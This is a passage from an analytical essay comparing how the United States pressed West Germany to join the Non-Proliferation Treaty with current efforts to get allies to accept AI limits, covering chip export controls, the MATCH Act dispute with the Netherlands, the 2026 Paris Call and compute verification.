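The question reopened because Germans began to doubt the American guarantee. In February 2025, days before the election that brought him to power, the Christian Democrat Friedrich Merz said Germany should talk to France and Britain about nuclear protection. In March, President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss extending the French deterrent to allies. A minority of German commentators argued that the country should build its own bomb, which Merz ruled out.

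A year later France and Germany set up a joint panel on deterrence. Höller (2026), in *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans*, reported that a senior Pentagon official's comments suggested the Trump administration tacitly backed it. On 17 July 2026 Merz announced "a new common path" with France, according to Xinhua's *German, French leaders pledge closer defense cooperation* (2026). German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise for the first time that year, and Germany would stay in NATO's nuclear sharing. Macron said France would always pay for its own arsenal.

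Germany had also temporarily hosted a nuclear-capable French Rafale fighter at its Nörvenich air base, near Cologne, Höller (2026) reported in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*. The South China Morning Post's *France and Germany reach nuclear deal as Europe builds up defences* (2026) reported the agreement alongside Germany's plan to have Europe's strongest conventional military by 2039. Together these reports suggest a division of labour in which France keeps the warheads and Germany supplies much of the conventional force.

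The NPT allows more of this than the German debate sometimes assumes. France joined the treaty in 1992, so Article I binds it as it binds the United States, and the interpretations that Washington gave its allies in 1967 are the natural guide to what the article allows.

| Arrangement | Does the NPT allow it? |
|---|---|
| A French promise to defend Germany with nuclear weapons | Yes, since nothing changes hands |
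| Consultation, joint exercises, German conventional support | Yes, if France alone can decide to fire |
| French warheads in Germany under French guard | Yes on the American reading, but the 1990 treaty excludes the former East Germany |
| French warheads on German aircraft in wartime | Allowed on the argument NATO uses for American ones, which Russia disputes |
| A European force that owns its warheads jointly | No, because Article I bars transfer to any recipient |
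| A federated European state that inherits the French arsenal | Yes on the American reading, which Moscow never endorsed |
| A German bomb | No, and the 1990 treaty forbids it too |

Neither treaty has a provision on paying for another country's weapons, so a German contribution would probably be lawful if it gave Germany no ownership or control of them. Macron's statement means the question has no practical importance for now.

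Everything that Merz and Macron announced in July 2026 falls in the first two rows. In the 1974 debate, Moersch quoted his minister, Walter Scheel, as saying that no sovereign government would give up even part of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. France still takes that view, which limits what Germany can get from Paris more tightly than the NPT does. To build its own bomb, Germany could use the NPT's withdrawal clause, but it would still have to break the treaty on which its unification rests.

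## Did pressure or bargaining decide the outcome?

Between 1954 and 1975 West Germany refrained from building a bomb, signed the NPT and then ratified it. These decisions had different causes, but scholars debating whether American pressure or West German bargaining decided the outcome tend to treat them as one. Dependence on American protection explains much of why Bonn built no bomb. It doesn't explain the timing of the signature well, because Brandt signed after Washington had stopped pressing. Bonn delayed ratification mainly to wait for an inspection agreement that it had itself insisted on.

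### Did Bonn want a bomb?

The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, dates West Germany's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969. There is good evidence of a pursuit for a few of those years. Alexander Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, a study of American alliances and nuclear weapons, traces that pursuit to July 1956, when the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the army by a third. Although Washington tried to dispel the report, Adenauer wrote to Dulles that Europe was losing confidence in the United States, and that autumn he predicted in a letter that American troops would leave Germany within three or four years. In October he moved Strauss from the ministry for atomic affairs to the ministry of defence. The talks with France and Italy came next, and in February 1957 Adenauer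 told journalists that West Germany might make nuclear weapons with France on French soil.

De Gaulle's decision in June 1958 to stop the nuclear part of those talks ended West Germany's closest approach to a bomb, and Bonn did not start another project. There is little evidence that it pursued a bomb after that. In 1962 American officials, with British help, checked whether Paris and Bonn were working together on nuclear weapons and found nothing concrete. The American embassy in Bonn saw no "deliberate intention" to begin a programme, but advised Washington to assume a "latent" one.

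Much of the American worry concerned Germans who did not yet hold power. In 1961 State Department officials wanted to settle the matter while Adenauer was in office, because Strauss, who was thirty-nine years younger, might succeed him. Johnson told Harold Wilson in December 1964 that some German teenager might otherwise turn into "a 20-year-old little Hitler". Schrafstetter cites a State Department memorandum titled "Dangers from a Psychotic Germany", whose writer feared that Germany might seek some adventure with the East if it were shut out of the nuclear club. These fears help explain American policy, but they are not evidence of what Bonn was planning.

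Rumours continued into 1969, the year West Germany signed the treaty. Alex Bollfrass's *Strategic Gossip* reports that British officials were alarmed that March when senior Frenchmen told them of secret West German projects to extract plutonium. An adviser to de Gaulle said that the Germans really wanted a national nuclear force. These claims were second-hand, and they came from a neighbour that had nuclear weapons and did not want West Germany to have them. The growth of the civilian nuclear industry is better established. The American scholar George Quester estimated in 1970 that within several years West German power reactors would make enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year, but a country that wanted only electricity would have built the same reactors.

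Küntzel's interpretation is the least charitable to Bonn. According to the publisher's summary of his English edition, *Bonn & The Bomb* (1994), West German governments of all persuasions planned for the country to become a nuclear power. Such a plan is hard to reconcile with the fact that Brandt wondered in January 1967 whether Bonn might gain by widening the 1954 pledge. Schrafstetter's explanation does not require a plan. From the mid-1950s, Bonn valued the mere possibility of a West German bomb as leverage in any talks with Moscow about reunification, and it would lose that leverage if it gave up the option.

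Other writers emphasize NATO. Andreas Lutsch, in *The Persistent Legacy*, argues that Germany has never been an ordinary non-nuclear state, and studies Bonn's efforts to change its role as host to American weapons. A government seeking more say over American warheads does not need its own, and building one may hurt its chances. Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma* describes West German leaders who often thought about a bomb but never began to develop one. The talks of 1957 and 1958 came closer to development than that suggests, but it seems right for the 1960s. In that decade Bonn wanted to keep the option, but there is no good evidence that Bonn was acting on it.

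### Threats joined to promises

Gerzhoy disputes the usual view that a strong ally's protection removes the need for a bomb. He argues that a state in a dangerous place can never be sure its protector will still be there in twenty years, so it will be interested in nuclear weapons however good the guarantee looks today. By his count, twelve of the twenty-seven states under American protection in the Cold War explored or pursued them. The protector must therefore threaten to abandon its ally if the ally continues its nuclear efforts, and promise to maintain or increase its protection if the ally stops. Success depends on how badly the ally needs the protector's forces, and few countries needed them more than West Germany.

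His main evidence for the late 1960s is a February 1968 conversation in which Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told Rainer Barzel, the leader of the CDU/CSU deputies, that West Germany had to depend on collective security. Rostow warned that if it refused to sign and defended itself with its own nuclear weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and go through a period in which it "might well be destroyed". The warning was blunter than anything Rusk is known to have told Bonn about the treaty.

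Lanoszka does not think Rostow's threat decided anything. The West Germans had already ruled out building their own bomb, so Rostow was warning against something they were not going to do. Barzel's memorandum to Kiesinger about the conversation did not mention the threat, and Kiesinger did not sign the treaty. Lanoszka also cites Jonas Schneider and Makreeta Lahti, who found that Johnson's government had settled on "patience, explanation and friendly persuasion". Schneider disputed Gerzhoy's article directly in an exchange with him, Schneider and Gerzhoy (2016), *Correspondence*.

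Bonn had already ruled out a bomb, but this does little to weaken Gerzhoy's argument, since it may have done so because it knew how Washington would react. Barzel may still have told Kiesinger about the threat in person. A stronger objection is that Rostow was talking about a country that both refused to sign and armed itself, which nobody in Kiesinger's cabinet was proposing. He was also partly describing a danger that already came with that choice, since a West Germany building a bomb outside NATO would have been at risk from the Soviet Union whether or not an American pointed it out.

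Gerzhoy also points to a change in Kiesinger's position. Kiesinger complained of "atomic complicity" in early 1967, but later that year he privately assured the Americans that Bonn would not stand in the treaty's way. Gerzhoy attributes this change to "heavy US pressure". The conversation with Barzel cannot have caused it, because that came afterwards. Lanoszka suggests that the early outburst was a bargaining tool, and Kiesinger's own remark that the uproar had helped his negotiating position supports this view.

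American pressure did work on other occasions. In 1963 Bonn signed the treaty banning nuclear tests above ground, although its leaders feared that East Germany would gain recognition by signing too. Bonn had no weapons to test, so it gave up little. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that Washington also intervened in West German politics that year, after Adenauer's friendship treaty with de Gaulle, to secure a pro-American chancellor. Lanoszka answers that Adenauer's own party had agreed in 1961 that he would step down. Even if Trachtenberg is right, the intervention concerned Bonn's ties with France.

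### Miller's questions

Nicholas Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, admires Gerzhoy's work and thinks it explains West Germany's interest in a bomb, which a rival theory does not. Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs argued that an ally is unlikely to want a bomb when its protector shares all its serious threats and can deal with them. The United States shared West Germany's only serious threat, stationed hundreds of thousands of soldiers there and let West German troops handle American warheads. On that theory, Bonn should have had no interest in a bomb.

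Miller then asks what it takes to assure an ally. Gerzhoy's answer is troops and consultation on strategy, but he does not say how many troops or what sort of consultation. He also thinks that dropping the Multilateral Force weakened Bonn's confidence, and from this Miller infers that the assurance must also have included a share in controlling the weapons. One possible reply is that Bonn lost the Multilateral Force for good in 1966, got a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group instead, and began no weapons project. If so, troops and consultation were enough to keep West Germany from building a bomb, though not enough to make it sign the treaty.

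Miller's harder question is why, if Washington was going to threaten its allies, they did not foresee it and leave nuclear weapons alone. He suggests that Bonn may have hoped to keep its work secret, though this fits badly with Adenauer's remark to the press, and the Americans knew that the three countries were up to something. He also suggests that Bonn may have meant to trade the programme for more protection. Schrafstetter's point about reunification suggests a similar motive, with Bonn bargaining with Moscow for reunification.

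Miller argues that the United States had no reputation for enforcing non-proliferation before the 1970s, so Bonn did not expect harsh treatment. This seems the best explanation for the 1950s, when Britain had a bomb, France was working on one, and Washington had abandoned neither. By 1962, however, Kennedy was talking of withdrawing American troops, and West German leaders could hardly have expected the same indulgence as Britain.

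### Troops, bargaining and the change of government

Lanoszka argues that an ally judges a nuclear guarantee less by verbal promises than by the guarantor's conventional forces on its soil, which would be in the fight from the start. The ally can tolerate considerable doubt while those forces stay, but starts to think about a bomb when it expects a large withdrawal. He sees Adenauer's behaviour in 1956 as an example of this pattern, and the letter about the troops leaving strongly supports that reading.

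Lanoszka thinks a protector has trouble dissuading an ally that has become interested in a bomb. Threatening to remove more troops only adds to the fear that prompted the interest. The best tool left is the ally's economic and technological dependence, but he finds that West Germany was too rich and too important for this to work well. His main example is the quarrel over offset payments, in which American hints about troop cuts achieved little. In the first year of the 1964 agreement, Bonn paid 267 million dollars of a promised 1.14 billion. A vaguer threat was unlikely to make Bonn sign a treaty if a threat about troops could not make it pay its bills.

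The history of the American garrison makes it hard to say how believable any threat to leave was. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) recounts how successive US governments tried and failed to withdraw their troops from Western Europe in the first decade of the Cold War. West German leaders therefore had reason to believe that the Americans wanted to leave, but they could also see that the troops were still there.

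Küntzel's explanation is the simplest. He argues that Bonn kept as many options open as it could and made concessions only when it got something in return, above all freedom for its nuclear industry. *At What Cost Perfection?* describes the same bargain from the perspective of non-nuclear countries in general. They would accept discrimination in weapons but refused "double discrimination", a second set of disadvantages in peaceful technology. The paper's evidence includes Brandt's speech to the Bundestag on 27 April 1967.

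Keith Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*, is among those who attribute the outcome to the elections of September 1969, because the final decision to sign came only then. Lanoszka comes close to this view. He notes that the Soviet bloc would take Ostpolitik seriously only if Bonn accepted the Oder-Neisse border, joined the NPT and dropped the Hallstein Doctrine, under which it refused diplomatic relations with countries that recognised East Germany. Kiesinger could not meet these conditions because of his own party, but Brandt could.

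### Five moments

The explanations can be compared at five points. Some of the entries are inferences, because the writers did not all address every date.

| Moment | What happened | Gerzhoy: threats and promises | Lanoszka: troops and dependence | Küntzel: bargaining | Change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge of 1954 | Bonn renounced production at home only | Bonn still wants a bomb. *Partly fits* | Little interest until troops seem likely to go. *Fits* | Bonn gives up as little as it can. *Fits* | No prediction |
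| End of the fleet, 1966 | Erhard gave way, and no weapons project followed | Weaker assurance revives interest in a bomb. *Fits badly* | No revival while troops stay. *Fits* | Bonn wants something in return. *Partly fits* | A CDU chancellor clings to the fleet. *Fits badly* |
| Deadlock of 1968 | Kiesinger did not sign, despite warnings | Warnings lead to signature. *Fits badly* | Warnings achieve little. *Fits* | Bonn waits for better terms. *Partly fits* | Strauss can block signature. *Fits* |
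| Signature, 1969 | Brandt signed within six weeks | Signature follows pressure. *Fits badly* | Other motives decide, at no particular date. *Partly fits* | Signature follows better terms. *Partly fits* | Signature soon after the election. *Fits* |
| Ratification, 1975 | Bonn waited for the inspection agreement and its partners | Little resistance remains. *Partly fits* | Need for American technology prevails. *Fits* | Ratification waits for inspection terms. *Fits* | Quick ratification. *Fits badly* |

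Küntzel and the historians who doubt that Bonn wanted a national bomb would expect almost the same conduct at each of these five dates, so the dates do not establish which of them is right. A government protecting its industry and its place in NATO would have bargained over the treaty just as hard as one secretly keeping a path to the bomb.

Gerzhoy's account fits the evidence worst in the two years that matter most for the treaty. Bonn refused to sign in 1968, when the Americans were warning it, and signed in 1969, when Nixon had forbidden his officials to press. An American document that Lanoszka quotes even credited the "absence of pressure" with reducing emotional resistance in Germany. Gerzhoy could reply that he is explaining why West Germany gave up the bomb, and that signing only made this official, but then his explanation should end well before 1969.

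What West German leaders said to each other supports him better. Brandt warned that if Bonn stayed out, nobody would show solidarity with it. Bahr wrote in mid-1968 that West Germany could not risk acting alone against its allies, and that a strained relationship with its American protector would be much more serious than isolation in general. Kiesinger said in 1966 that Bonn could not reject a non-proliferation treaty. Three years later he admitted that in the end nothing could be done against a superpower, "and you will have to sign". He also called his country "a virtual protectorate of the USA".

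Lanoszka accepts all this, but calls the coercion "more psychic than actual". The distinction is fair, though it concedes more to Gerzhoy than Lanoszka seems to think, because a chancellor who believes he will have to sign is under pressure even if no one has threatened him recently. This kind of pressure cannot determine when he signs, however, as Kiesinger felt it for three years and did not sign.

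Lanoszka's theory fits the evidence in the table fairly well, partly because it claims less. He attributes the signature to Ostpolitik and the election, neither of which concerns troops. The troop withdrawals agreed in 1967 are harder to reconcile with the other part of his theory, since by his reasoning they should have made a bomb more attractive. West German officials asked for new guarantees but did not turn to weapons work. The cut may have been too small, or the treaty talks may have given officials another way to express their anxiety.

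Lanoszka also overlooks the evidence that best supports his argument. He measures American economic leverage mostly in money and thinks the international side of the story had largely ended by 1970. But the risk to West Germany's supply of American nuclear fuel was a main argument for ratifying in 1974. That reliance on American fuel is very close to the kind of technological dependence that Lanoszka thinks can sway an ally.

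Bargaining explains much of the treaty's text and nearly all of the wait from 1969 to 1973. It explains the signature less well, because Brandt got little that Kiesinger could not have had. Küntzel would have to argue that Bonn accepted less than it had been demanding. That is possible, but it would mean that something other than the terms on offer had changed.

The change of government best explains when West Germany signed the treaty, but it explains very little else. Erhard, a Christian Democrat, had already given up the shared fleet. The new coalition signed quickly but took years to ratify, and many Christian Democrats voted with it to ratify.

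### Do threats make allies want the bomb?

Lanoszka has a more general objection to Gerzhoy. If fear of abandonment makes allies want nuclear weapons, it is odd that threatening to abandon them would make them stop. Gerzhoy's answer is that the threat comes with a promise. Matt Korda (2018), who compares West Germany with South Korea, similarly argues that protectors need to use both guarantees and threats, because relying on either alone is likely to drive an ally into hedging.

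A survey conducted between November 2023 and March 2024 offers some evidence on this question. It asked 110 foreign policy experts and officials in sixteen European NATO countries, including Germany, to rate their support for their own country getting nuclear weapons on a scale from 1 to 5. Half were serving or had served in government. They rated their support at present and in four hypothetical situations. Average support was as follows.

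| Situation | Average support (3 is neutral) |
|---|---|
| Today | 1.9 |
| Their own country doubles its defence spending | 2.06 |
| The American president will not defend the country unless it spends more | 2.18 |
| The American president will not defend it, or withdraws all American troops, with no conditions | 2.35 |

A conditional threat to withdraw protection raised support for a bomb less than an unconditional withdrawal did. This agrees with Gerzhoy, since an ally that can still save the alliance by complying has less reason to arm itself. Lanoszka can point out that the conditional threat also raised support, and that announcements about leaving had the largest effect. Both effects were modest, and most respondents opposed a bomb even in the worst case.

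The survey is limited evidence about the 1960s. The sample was small and did not represent European elites as a whole. Respondents had an incentive to exaggerate, because a warning that allies might go nuclear could help keep the Americans in Europe. The hypothetical president also wanted more defence spending, whereas Rostow's warning was about nuclear weapons themselves, and nobody asked respondents how they would react to a threat like his. Their countries had been members of the NPT for decades, while Kiesinger was deciding whether to join.

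### If events had gone differently

Gerzhoy's theory is hard to test on West Germany in the 1960s because there was no bomb project for American threats to stop. The threats could at most prevent one, and it is very hard to prove that a threat prevented something nobody had started. If de Gaulle had not returned to power in June 1958, the French, Germans and Italians might have continued their nuclear work. Washington would then have had to decide whether to stop it by threatening to withdraw American troops from West Germany, which would have tested the theory on a government that was working towards a bomb.

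A different election result in September 1969 is easier to imagine. If the far-right NPD had won the few extra votes it needed to enter parliament, the most likely result would have been another Grand Coalition, with Strauss still able to threaten a break. Kiesinger expected to sign eventually, so this would probably have delayed West Germany's signature, though it is impossible to say for how long. But Moscow was refusing to ratify until West Germany signed, and without Brandt's promise to Gromyko the treaty might well not have taken effect in March 1970.

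Harder American pressure probably would not have persuaded Kiesinger to sign in the summer of 1969, with an election so close. The autumn of 1968 is less clear. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, West Germany needed American protection more than at any time since the Berlin crisis, which by Gerzhoy's logic should have made a threat very effective. But threatening to abandon Bonn then would have alarmed every other ally and pleased Moscow, so exploiting West Germany's dependence was riskiest for Washington when that dependence was greatest.

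An earlier inspection agreement might not have sped up ratification much. If Euratom and the IAEA had signed in early 1972, the bill would have reached the Bundestag while Brandt was losing his majority there, and he could not have been sure of passing it before the election that November.

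## What does the case suggest about pressing allies on AI?

Writers who want governments to limit AI by treaty often start from the NPT. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a paper on controlling the computing power that developers use to train AI, ranks the NPT and the IAEA among the strongest precedents, because together they produced rules that states agreed on, enforced and verified. That description is generous, since inspectors reached West Germany late and Iraq hid a great deal from them. The West German case bears mainly on the narrower question of how a powerful state gets a friendly one to accept limits.

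### Where allies fit in the published proposals

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) follows the nuclear model closely. It proposes an international agency to monitor safety and a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would deny the most advanced AI chips to states that did not join. It treats the American chip export controls of October 2022 as the beginning of this regime, and says they are meant to curb misuse, especially by non-allied states. Allies would join the United States in a separate partnership of governments and companies. The plan therefore relies on allies wanting to join, but West Germany, already a NATO member, held out for sixteen months after the NPT opened for signature before signing.

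Other proposals would bring allies in later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty plans, reports that many people consider a treaty among many countries ideal, while some think one between two countries is more feasible in the short term. The campaign group PauseAI, for example, prioritizes the United States and China, then the European Union.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. It notes that the NPT left the details of inspection to later agreements between each country and the IAEA, and suggests that an AI treaty could do the same. The treaty could then open for signature sooner. A reluctant ally would also get a second chance to negotiate, as West Germany did when it withheld ratification until Euratom and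 the IAEA had settled the details of inspection.

The critics mainly object that the two technologies differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, lists two differences: private companies play a much larger part in AI, and governments do not agree on its risks as they did on those of the bomb after Hiroshima. This disagreement could make allies especially hard to persuade. Nobody in Bonn doubted that nuclear weapons were dangerous, yet many West Germans still suspected that the treaty was meant to hold back their industry. An ally that also doubted the dangers of AI would have even more reason for such suspicion.

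### Chip tools and the tiered rule

On AI, Washington has mainly pressed its allies to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips, and has not yet asked them to limit their own AI. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japan's Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon also make chipmaking equipment. American controls would have had large gaps without the Netherlands and Japan.

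Both restricted sales in 2023. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* that they acted partly because of American pressure, often discreetly, and tried to avoid Chinese retaliation. As Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, points out, the Dutch government criticised the American restrictions that year, introduced its own anyway and has tightened them several times since. Washington usually tightened first and gave both countries time to follow, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

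In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried something more sweeping, a Commerce Department rule that sorted the world into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies and partners could buy them almost freely, countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them at all, and most other countries faced caps. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the middle tier, including Poland and Portugal, which are also in NATO. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, partly, it said, because giving dozens of countries second-tier status would damage relations with them. Ambassador Grewe had made much the same complaint about the NPT, but Washington could not remove the two classes of state from that treaty without giving up the treaty's purpose.

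### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. The bill would give the relevant American agencies 150 days after enactment to publish regulations, and would require new ones every year after that (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If allies had not matched the American controls by the deadline, the Commerce Department would apply them to allied companies itself. It would do so through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American jurisdiction to foreign goods that use American software, technology or components (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). The bill names five Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and SMIC, and would cut them off from foreign equipment, servicing and technical support.

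The Netherlands limited exports of some of ASML's older machines in 2023, and ASML has never shipped its most advanced ones to China. The bill would cover more of the older machines, as well as the servicing of machines that Chinese factories already own. ASML would lose a lot of money. CSIS puts China's share of ASML's revenue in 2025 at 27 per cent, while a member of the Dutch parliament put it at 33 per cent and said the company expected about 20 per cent in 2026.

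The Dutch government set out its position in May in written answers to that member, published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026). It shared its partners' worries about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology and had controls of its own. But it judged each licence application on its merits, whereas the bill would refuse applications by default. Above all, it held that each country was responsible for its own export law.

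In June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to raise his objections with the commerce secretary and members of Congress, a trip he called "exceptional" (The Star, *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*, 2026). By November the tone was harsher, and the foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that if the act passed, his government would ask the US administration not to enforce it. Congress was negotiating to attach the act to the annual defence bill, and his first aim was to get it out (Xinhua, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*, 2026).

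He also asked other EU governments for support, and the EU's trade commissioner voiced serious concerns on 30 November. On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, criticised the bill beside President Macron in Paris (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026)). The Dutch found more support than Brandt had expected West Germany to get if it stayed out of the NPT, because they were defending a European industry and nobody suspected them of wanting a weapon.

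The Dutch government gave way to quiet American pressure in 2023 and resisted public deadlines in 2026. West German resistance had similarly eased in 1969, after Nixon told his officials not to press. The switch to public deadlines could explain the Dutch change, but so could the size of the request, since the Americans were asking for much more in 2026. Another possible explanation comes from CSIS, which says that American tariffs and repeated threats to invade a NATO ally had made co-operation with Washington harder to defend at home.

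The two cases also differ in what the rival wanted. Moscow wanted West Germany to sign the NPT, so Bonn was resisting both superpowers. Beijing wants the Dutch to refuse American demands to restrict ASML, and Chinese state media have reported the quarrel at length, as in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The MATCH Act is meant to get allies to help restrict China, whereas the NPT restricted the allies themselves. A closer parallel to the NPT would be an American–Chinese agreement that limited what French or British companies could build.

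### What the allies want, and who signed in Paris

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of President Macron's meeting on 9 November 2026, gives some idea of what allies would accept. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, clearer responsibility for developers, and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies that day, with the text open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies a day later. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed.

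| Country | Main interest of its own | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| France | The AI developer Mistral, and a leading role in setting rules | Signed, as host |
| Netherlands | ASML's sales, and control of its own export policy | Signed |
| Britain | Taking international AI standards to the G20 in 2027 | On the later list |
| Japan | Chip-making equipment | On the later list |
| South Korea | Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China | On neither list |
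| Germany | AI developers of its own, such as Black Forest Labs | On neither list, though Black Forest Labs signed |
| United States | Home of most of the leading developers | Did not sign |

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that neither the United States nor China signed the declaration, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Google and Meta did not sign either, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

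These governments do not all want the same thing. France was not among the first signatories when leaders from more than twenty countries called in September for stronger human control of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later it hosted its own declaration. Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an earlier Paris summit in February 2025, but it signed this one and wants to take the subject to the G20, as Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports. South Korea's position shows up mostly in trade. CSIS notes that Samsung and SK Hynix have been getting one-year waivers to import foreign lithography machines for their factories in China, so their business there depends on decisions that other governments can reverse every year.

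The wording of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also varied. The Élysée and Dutch versions list "verification" among the subjects on which signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian version omits it. This may be only a late edit, but the NPT's history gives some reason to notice it, since the meaning of "verification" divided Euratom, Washington and Moscow for years.

### Consulting allies before settling with the rival

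In the autumn of 1966 Rusk tried the treaty's central wording on the Soviets before he showed it to Bonn, and Kiesinger was soon complaining of "atomic complicity". To avoid repeating this with an AI treaty, Washington would show a draft to governments such as the Dutch, the Japanese and the French before agreeing it with Beijing. PauseAI favours the opposite order. The proposal for an American-led partnership of allies comes closer because it would give them a place to be consulted, though a partnership for developing AI would not commit Washington to consulting them on a treaty.

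There is a serious case for talking to China first, because it may be impossible to get China to accept a text that twenty allies have already amended. Rusk at first kept his text from the allies for a similar reason. But he then spent a year explaining it to Bonn, and negotiators of an AI agreement might not have a year to spare.

Allies also have reason to fear that Washington will bargain with China over the controls they have already adopted. CSIS describes a White House seeking an economic détente with China while Congress pushed for tighter controls. If Washington relaxed its restrictions in a trade deal, the Netherlands and Japan would have given up sales for a policy Washington had abandoned. Washington could easily promise to consult them before any such deal, and that might do more for co-operation than a deadline.

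### The same inspection for the strongest powers

Johnson's offer to open American civilian nuclear plants to IAEA inspection was a small concession for the United States, and it helped to reduce West German opposition to the treaty. To make a similar offer on AI, the American and Chinese governments would have to open their own companies' work to the same evaluators who examine companies in smaller countries.

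Part of this already exists on paper. In Paris, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the same text as Mistral, including a commitment to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. But they promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text covers only the companies that signed it, which leaves out Google and Meta, whereas Johnson's offer covered the whole American civilian nuclear industry.

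The draft agreement on superintelligence goes further, because it would forbid everyone to build such a system. It would have no equivalent of the five nuclear-weapon states, so it would avoid the inequality that Grewe and Strauss objected to most. But the countries with the most to give up would have to accept the ban too, and in the 1960s neither superpower considered giving up its own weapons in return for West Germany's signature.

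### Inspection that protects trade secrets

The West German precedent is the rule that confined routine inspectors to "strategic points". An AI inspector would need to find out how much computing a company had done, and perhaps for what purpose, without seeing its code, training data or weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that secret data centres would become much less likely if world powers began tracking the location of all AI chips. Tracking chips discloses little about what a company does with them, so allies might accept it fairly easily. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites research on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", tamper-resistant devices that would sit with the chips and check whether a computation obeys an agreed rule without revealing its content. These devices resemble Schnippenkoetter's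 "black boxes", which never replaced inspectors in the most sensitive plants, so allies would be unwise to rely on the new devices before anyone has shown that they work.

Accounting for computing would run into the same problem of scale as accounting for plutonium. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. In ninety days, or 7,776,000 seconds, it performs

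100,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10^26 operations.

If the inspector's figures are accurate to 5 per cent, about 3.9 × 10^25 operations could go unexplained. That is nearly four times the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Inspectors can weigh a stock of plutonium at the end of the year, but for a finished computation they have only the records kept by the company they are inspecting.

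### Fixed terms and reviews

Bonn got a fixed first term for the NPT, though a much longer one than it wanted. A short term would suit an agreement on AI better than one on nuclear weapons, because a limit on AI that makes sense this year may be pointless or far too loose in two years. An ally would also more readily accept a limit on its companies if it knew when the limit would expire.

But a fixed end date gives every party a reason to prepare for it. A country could obey the limits while buying chips and training staff, then move very quickly when they expired. Allowing withdrawal on short notice creates the same danger. A state leaving the NPT with no weapons programme would still have to produce the material for a bomb, whereas one leaving an AI agreement might already have the data centres.

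*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* covers the objectives of such agreements and withdrawal from them. Its examples include the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences, announced in 2001, and Russia's suspension of the New START arms treaty in 2023. In both cases a nuclear power pulled back. Bonn had worried about being the party that could not realistically leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and smaller allies in an AI agreement might well have the same worry.

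Allies have had no such protection so far. The Paris Call has no term or review date. The MATCH Act requires annual regulations, but American officials would write them and judge whether the allies had done enough.

### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that Bonn depended on American troops and nuclear weapons, which Washington could threaten to withdraw, while Washington has made no similar promise to protect allies from hostile AI. It could threaten to reduce its military support instead, and CSIS reports a worry that allies who refuse to follow American controls might lose weapons or intelligence. That would be a large threat to make over machine exports, and it would alarm every other ally, the same problem as threatening Bonn after the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

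American chips are a more natural source of leverage, and resemble the enriched uranium that Bonn feared losing in 1974. But the United States also depends on the Dutch, because the most advanced American chips need ASML's machines. West Germany never supplied the American nuclear arsenal with anything so hard to replace, so the Dutch can refuse American demands more safely than Bonn could.

Software is also much easier to spread than plutonium. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, and some developers, including Mistral, publish them on purpose. In Paris the developers acknowledged the risk that others will strip the safeguards out of such models, but also wanted to preserve the benefits of releasing them. Inspectors can't keep an inventory of a model that exists in thousands of copies. This is why the "NPT for AI" is really an agreement about chips, which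 would not do much about models already in circulation.

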